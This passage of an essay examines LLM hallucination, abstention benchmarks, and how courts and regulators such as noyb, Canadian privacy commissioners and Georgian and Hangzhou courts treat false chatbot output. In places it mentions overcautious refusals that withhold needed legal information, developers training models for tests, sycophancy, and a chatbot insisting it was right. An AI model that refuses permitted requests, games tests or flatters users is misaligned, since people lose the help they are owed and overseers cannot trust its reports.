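These tests may themselves alter the incentives. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a model that gets half the questions right and makes few errors, a wrong answer lowers the score about as much as a right answer raises it, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's high overall score to its lower rate of hallucination. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues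 surveyed in 2025 would have given Argon no credit for that.

### What abstention costs

A low guess rate does not measure how much a model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on one list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must determine how confident to be in its answer.

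For a model that does know something, every confidence threshold above zero loses some right answers. If a calibrated model is 60% confident on each of ten questions, a threshold of 75% makes it abstain on all ten. This prevents four wrong answers but loses six right ones and, as with gpt-5-thinking-mini, lowers the model's headline accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A lawyer who will look up every case anyway might prefer ten leads, six of them good. But when someone asks about a neighbour's criminal record and has no way to check the answer, both people are better off if the model abstains.

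Refusals can also do harm. To test how graders might score answers to legal questions, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three samples for each of six questions, including one broad refusal. The refusals contained no unsupported claims, but they withheld information that the user needed and the law clearly supplied. In the appeal example, a person told only to consult a lawyer would not learn that the limit is 60 days. Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer an answer that states what the rule supports, says when it applies and asks for any missing fact. The sample is tiny and no real system wrote the answers, but it shows why legal advice needs more options than answering or abstaining.

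Abstention also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is 95% confident will get one answer in twenty wrong, and the reader won't know which one. Many models are less well calibrated. A model that has learned a false accusation from hundreds of web pages may be almost certain of it, and will repeat it under any reasonable penalty for wrong answers. Guo and Li's theory predicts that limited memory will also lead a model to accept some false citations with the same confidence as real ones, so raising the confidence threshold will not separate them. Removing the false pages from the training data can prevent the model from learning the accusation, and looking up citations in a legal database can catch the false ones.

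## Whether the explanation decides the remedy

Different remedies suit different errors, so an institution that misunderstands the cause of hallucination could ask for the wrong one. The charge of misdiagnosis is that courts and regulators have done this. It depends on four claims:

1. Courts and regulators mostly blame the training data.
2. That explanation is incomplete.
3. The cause they name shapes the remedy they choose.
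4. The remedies they choose take the place of training models to abstain or to report their uncertainty honestly.

The data explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact. It is much less clear that institutions mostly blame the data. *LeTennier* gives two causes, and most regulators that name a cause mention probability. Four Canadian privacy regulators did so in May 2026, after jointly investigating ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the models predict the next most likely word, which "may not be the most factually accurate". Nobody has counted court decisions by the cause they give, so courts may still mostly blame the data.

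An incomplete explanation does little harm if nobody acts on it. The criticism therefore depends mainly on whether explanations affect remedies and whether those remedies displace abstention.

### Advice to buy curated legal tools

Lawyers' advice to one another gives the clearest example of a remedy based on blaming the data. At an American Bar Association technology conference, the New York lawyer Robert Hawkins said that hallucinations appear most in free tools such as ChatGPT, which draw on large sources that include sites like Reddit, where people can post false information. He suggested paid tools that retrieve from limited datasets, according to the ABA Journal's *'Don't blame your associate' for your AI mistakes or hallucinations* (2026). For example, a lawyer could upload the Texas statutes and tell the tool to use those.

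Hawkins's advice to upload the statutes is better than his reason for it. Uploading them is a form of retrieval, which usually helps, but false posts on Reddit do not explain *Varghese*, a fake case that appeared in no document before ChatGPT produced it. A lawyer who believes that false sources cause hallucination may expect a tool with a clean library to be safe, but commercial legal products with such libraries still hallucinated when researchers tested them. Hawkins himself did not conclude that such tools are safe. He told lawyers to verify everything they submit, and he also blamed the models' tendency to please their users.

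At the same event, Judge Roy Ferguson of Texas pointed out that a tool might supply case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. Curation cannot prevent this, because both sets of cases belong in a good library.

A different explanation can lead to the opposite advice. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) starts from the fact that the models predict tokens rather than reason about law, and concludes that lawyers should show strong restraint even with systems adapted for legal work. Together with Hawkins, this is good evidence that the named cause can shape the remedy. But her premise doesn't adequately support her conclusion, because models that all predict tokens differ enormously in how often they guess. A buyer who knew this could ask a vendor how often its product reports that it found no authority and how often that report is correct, but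 neither Hawkins nor Gultekin-Várkonyi recommends asking this.

### The same duty under any theory

Courts, by contrast, order lawyers to check citations whatever cause of hallucination they name. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusual test of this, because it proposes a cause that none of the opinions discussed above mentions. The researchers use equations from physics to describe self-attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier words when it chooses the next one. In their account, the output can tip suddenly from sound law to fabrication. When they simulate a request like Schwartz's, the output repeats the facts of the case for two steps, gives correct analysis for six, and then cites *Varghese*.

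The simulation is weak evidence for the theory, because Restrepo and colleagues chose the numbers that represent facts, sound law and fabrication. They say the lawyer's unusual legal question tips the model into fabrication, but with their own numbers, fabrication starts sooner when the prompt omits that question.

Their legal advice does not depend on any of this, and they accept that "Courts do not need the tipping-point theory to sanction lawyers". They want lawyers to check every citation, because a run of accurate ones does not show that the next is real. A lawyer who thought Reddit caused the hallucinations would have the same duty to check.

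Companies that deploy chatbots can also be held responsible without any finding about why the chatbot was wrong. Li, Yi and Chen (2026), in *Accuracy paradox*, describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. The airline had to honour the refund policy its chatbot had made up.

Explanations may matter more before a case reaches court. Restrepo and colleagues report that lawyers in the early cases often said they had taken the chatbot for something like Westlaw, a curated legal database. This false belief about how the software works led them to skip the check. A judge who writes about "an AI database", as Fisher did, could encourage the same belief. A reader who learns only that hallucination comes from "insufficient training data" might reasonably suppose that a newer model with more data is safe. Poor explanations could plausibly do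 harm in these ways, but nobody seems to have measured how judges' explanations affect what lawyers check.

### What an accuracy rule leaves open

Data protection authorities must apply a statute that requires personal data to be accurate, whatever they believe about language models. Their interest in training data partly reflects this requirement. Slaughter and May's *Am I hallucinating?*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's consultation, has a heading that reads "Accuracy of training data is key", but it treats the purpose for which the information is used as decisive. Its example is a wrong date of birth, which might be used to price life insurance or in a school quiz. The harm depends on that use, and it is the same whether the date came from a bad web page or a guess.

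Li and colleagues argue that European regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They suggest that people may trust a system too much if it is usually right, and lose the habit of checking it. The worry is reasonable, but their own examples show that an accuracy rule can lead to remedies well beyond data cleaning. They report that Sweden's data protection authority lists retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to meet the rule. Software that withholds answers below a confidence threshold is abstaining, so at least one authority already treats abstention as a way to comply with the statute.

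Another dispute is whether the accuracy principle covers hallucinations at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article, describes them as newly generated content rather than copies of incorrect training data. That description does not fit every false output, since models do repeat some falsehoods they have learned. Jansen then argues that whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On that test, a wrong birth date stated as fact would presumably be personal data, however the model arrived at it.

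### Three ways to deal with a wrong birth date

On 29 April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained about OpenAI to the Austrian data protection authority. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

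Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. According to Christakis's IAPP article, OpenAI argued that this would violate the public's right to information about a public figure. Schrems also complained that OpenAI had not told him what data it held about him or where the data came from.

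noyb did not blame bad training data. It quoted OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as predicting the next most likely words, and objected that ChatGPT gave wrong dates "instead of telling users that it doesn't have the necessary data". That is a complaint about abstention, made more than a year before Kalai and colleagues published their paper. The GDPR, however, gives people a right to have wrong data corrected or erased, and no explicit right to have a chatbot admit ignorance. noyb therefore asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to order it to comply with the GDPR and with the request for access, and to impose a fine. The choice of technique was left to OpenAI.

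If a faulty web page had caused the error, the obvious remedy would be to correct the training data. Getting the same wrong date from ChatGPT each time would have been some evidence of such a page, but noyb does not say in its statement whether that happened.

Even if a faulty page existed, OpenAI might struggle to find it. In an unrelated complaint from the Netherlands about access to data, OpenAI explained that its training text is not organised by person and has no index like a search engine's. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports that OpenAI could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about the person. OpenAI did not find the complainant's address, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. A date of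 birth is a much worse search term because many people share it. Deleting the faulty page would also only remove the wrong date, and the model would still need to learn the right one or to abstain.

OpenAI can now correct an answer without correcting the model. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on the joint investigation reports that the company handles correction requests through web search, which lets the model find current public information about the person and use it in its response. This should work for Schrems if the search runs and finds a page with the right date. It is less useful for people who have no reliable information about them online.

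Blocking has also become more precise. In 2024, OpenAI maintained that it could block only everything about Schrems or nothing. By May 2026, according to the same Canadian summary, it had developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure while leaving other relevant information available. Christakis had predicted such filters in 2024. A regulator that had accepted OpenAI's earlier account as a permanent fact about language models would have been wrong within about two years.

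A filter suits a complainant who wants one false detail removed, but it doesn't help other people, who may not know what ChatGPT says about them. Training the model to abstain when unsure would help people who never complain. It also responds most directly to noyb, whose lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results should not generate data about individuals. It would only partly meet that demand, because the model would withhold some correct dates and still state wrong dates it had learned with confidence. With this training alone, OpenAI could not promise Schrems that the error would never return, so it would also need a filter or a correction to protect his individual right.

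The authorities have not ruled on any of this. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not for Austria alone. By then OpenAI had answered the access request, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing.

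noyb asked for a more specific remedy in March 2025, after ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. Jansen notes that the story gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune its model "to eliminate inaccurate results". This is a demand about post-training, so noyb cannot be accused of asking only for cleaner data. As worded, it asks for more than any known training method can deliver. A demand that the model abstain about private individuals it has little information on would be easier to meet and to test. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and it was still pending 20 months after filing.

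### What the Canadian regulators obtained

The Canadian investigation did reach findings, and it shows which remedies followed when regulators blamed word prediction. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history, but not the accuracy of their statements about people. They also found that its warnings were not prominent enough. GPT-3.5 gave no sources and GPT-4 gave them inconsistently, so users had no reliable way to check an answer.

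These findings concern measurement, warnings and verification, which would make sense under almost any theory of what causes hallucination. OpenAI's improvements include web search with links to sources, the correction process and the filter for specific details.

OpenAI also introduced a tool that masks personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in its training text. This addresses a separate finding that it had collected too much personal information. But a model trained on less information about someone has to guess more when asked about them, so masking, though good for privacy, could increase the need for abstention training.

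The measure in the regulators' summary closest to abstention is OpenAI's commitment to test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives. The model should refuse even if it could answer correctly, because the information is private. Refusing would also prevent guesses, but only about this small group of people.

### What courts think developers can do

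The technical explanation can matter more when someone sues a developer for negligence, because the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights organisation's lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

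Cason gave several independent reasons. A reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact in the circumstances, which included OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist had not believed it. Walters had no recoverable damages, and he had not shown negligence. OpenAI presented evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, while Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this standard would put OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT at all.

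The argument left out a middle position, that OpenAI could have released ChatGPT but trained it to guess less. The conversation offered some support for this. When the journalist first gave ChatGPT a link to the lawsuit, it correctly replied that it could not open links, and it produced the false summary only after he tried again. A plaintiff would have a better case on negligence if they could show that a known and affordable change in training would have made ChatGPT give the first response more consistently. Walters would still have lost on the other grounds, and Kalai and colleagues did not publish their paper until four months after the ruling.

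The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in a case reported in January 2026. A user surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it proved wrong, and suggested suing in that court. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court did not think current technology could guarantee accurate answers, so it considered whether the company had warned users clearly and taken the industry's usual technical measures. Liang lost because the company had given warnings and used retrieval.

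Both courts accepted that some errors are unavoidable, which is true of the models they were considering, but neither had to decide how many were avoidable. Both also compared the developer with its industry, so their standard could become stricter as practice changes. A developer that did not train its models to abstain might be negligent if most others did. But a court that looked only at common practice would find nothing wrong with rewarding guessing if most developers did it. A fuller explanation of hallucination would help the court see that developers could choose to train their models differently.

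The Regional Court of Hamburg had taken a stricter approach in September 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on X that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and issued a preliminary injunction that forbade the company to repeat the claim. Such an injunction does not depend on whether the company was careful. To comply, xAI must be able to prevent one particular statement, and a filter may be enough for that.

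Warnings also count differently in different areas of law. They helped OpenAI in Georgia and the developer in Hangzhou. The EU's taskforce on ChatGPT welcomed such measures but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. All three institutions accepted that chatbots produce false output, so their disagreement comes from the legal rules.

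### Whether other remedies crowd out abstention

None of these disputes shows a developer giving up abstention training because an authority wanted cleaner data. A developer can do both, since cleaning the data changes the text a model learns from, while abstention training changes how it answers. Developers have also reduced guessing without being ordered to. OpenAI's guess rate fell sharply in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis was already giving models credit for not guessing. The timing does not prove that the benchmark caused the drop, but customers and benchmarks are at least as likely to have influenced it as regulators, most of whom had not asked for abstention.

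Regulators do have influence, but more through informal pressure than through formal enforcement. Christakis, in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), points out that formal enforcement has achieved very little. Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The court had not published its reasons when Christakis wrote. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, however, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

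OpenAI made changes in the areas where the Italian authority had pressed it. This suggests that the problem with regulators' remedies is that they left out a useful demand, not that they drew effort away from it. If regulators had asked for models that guess less often, they might have got them sooner.

Displacement is more likely where a buyer or regulator sets a single target for accuracy. As explained earlier, the Department of Energy's minimum thresholds could favour the model that guesses more. Accuracy measures are also common in research on language models in law. Li and colleagues cite a review in which 80.7% of studies relied on quantitative measures, most often of how many predictions were correct. Such a measure may give no credit for abstention. A buyer who relied on it could reject a more cautious product without having formed a view about what causes hallucination.

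### What a better-informed rule might require

In the full technical account, missing facts, the statistics of pretraining and the scoring of answers all contribute to hallucination. A regulator that accepted this account could begin by requiring developers to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The Canadian regulators' complaint that OpenAI had not assessed the accuracy of its statements about people could naturally lead to such a report.

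A test of birthdays might use 500 well-documented public figures and 500 invented people whose names match nobody. For the invented people, the only correct response is that the model has no information. A program that refused every question would score 500 on the invented people and 0 on the public figures. One that always guessed might do well on the public figures but would get every invented person wrong. Reporting the two scores separately would expose both faults, and the regulator would not have to collect private people's birth dates. The regulator would probably also need some consenting volunteers, because abstaining may be harder when the training text mentions a real person once or twice.

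The regulator could also require tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose. It might put the same questions to a model twice, with a much larger penalty the second time. If the model did not then decline to answer more often, the developer could hardly claim that users can make the model more cautious by asking it to be.

A rule of this kind would not have to mention any cause. The technical explanation would help the regulator decide what to measure, but the measurements would still be useful if researchers later revised that explanation.

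The most obvious objection is that a company facing fines for wrong answers might block most questions about people, which would hinder journalists and voters. Christakis warns against fining every inaccuracy, including harmless ones such as a wrong guess at a celebrity's birthday. Reporting the share of questions a model answers correctly would make excessive refusal visible, but someone would still have to decide how much is excessive. Someone would also have to set the size of the penalty, which should depend on what people use the model for. Developers might also train their models for the test, so the regulator would need fresh questions and some evidence that models behave the same way in ordinary use.

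Legal powers also limit what regulators can do. Under the GDPR, an authority can demand information from a company and order it to bring its processing into line with the law, but only where personal data is involved, so it could examine false birthdays but not most invented court cases. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) acknowledges that the federal commissioner can only make recommendations, not issue orders. The European Commission may be able to do more. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a "very large search engine" under the Digital Services Act, which brings stricter duties, including assessing the risks the service poses to society. A high rate of confident false answers might qualify as such a risk, though the law was not written with hallucination in mind.

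Better reporting would not settle individual complaints either. In a test of a thousand questions, a false accusation of murder would count as one wrong answer, so a developer could publish an excellent score while its chatbot kept repeating the accusation. The man in Norway would still need OpenAI to stop that particular output.
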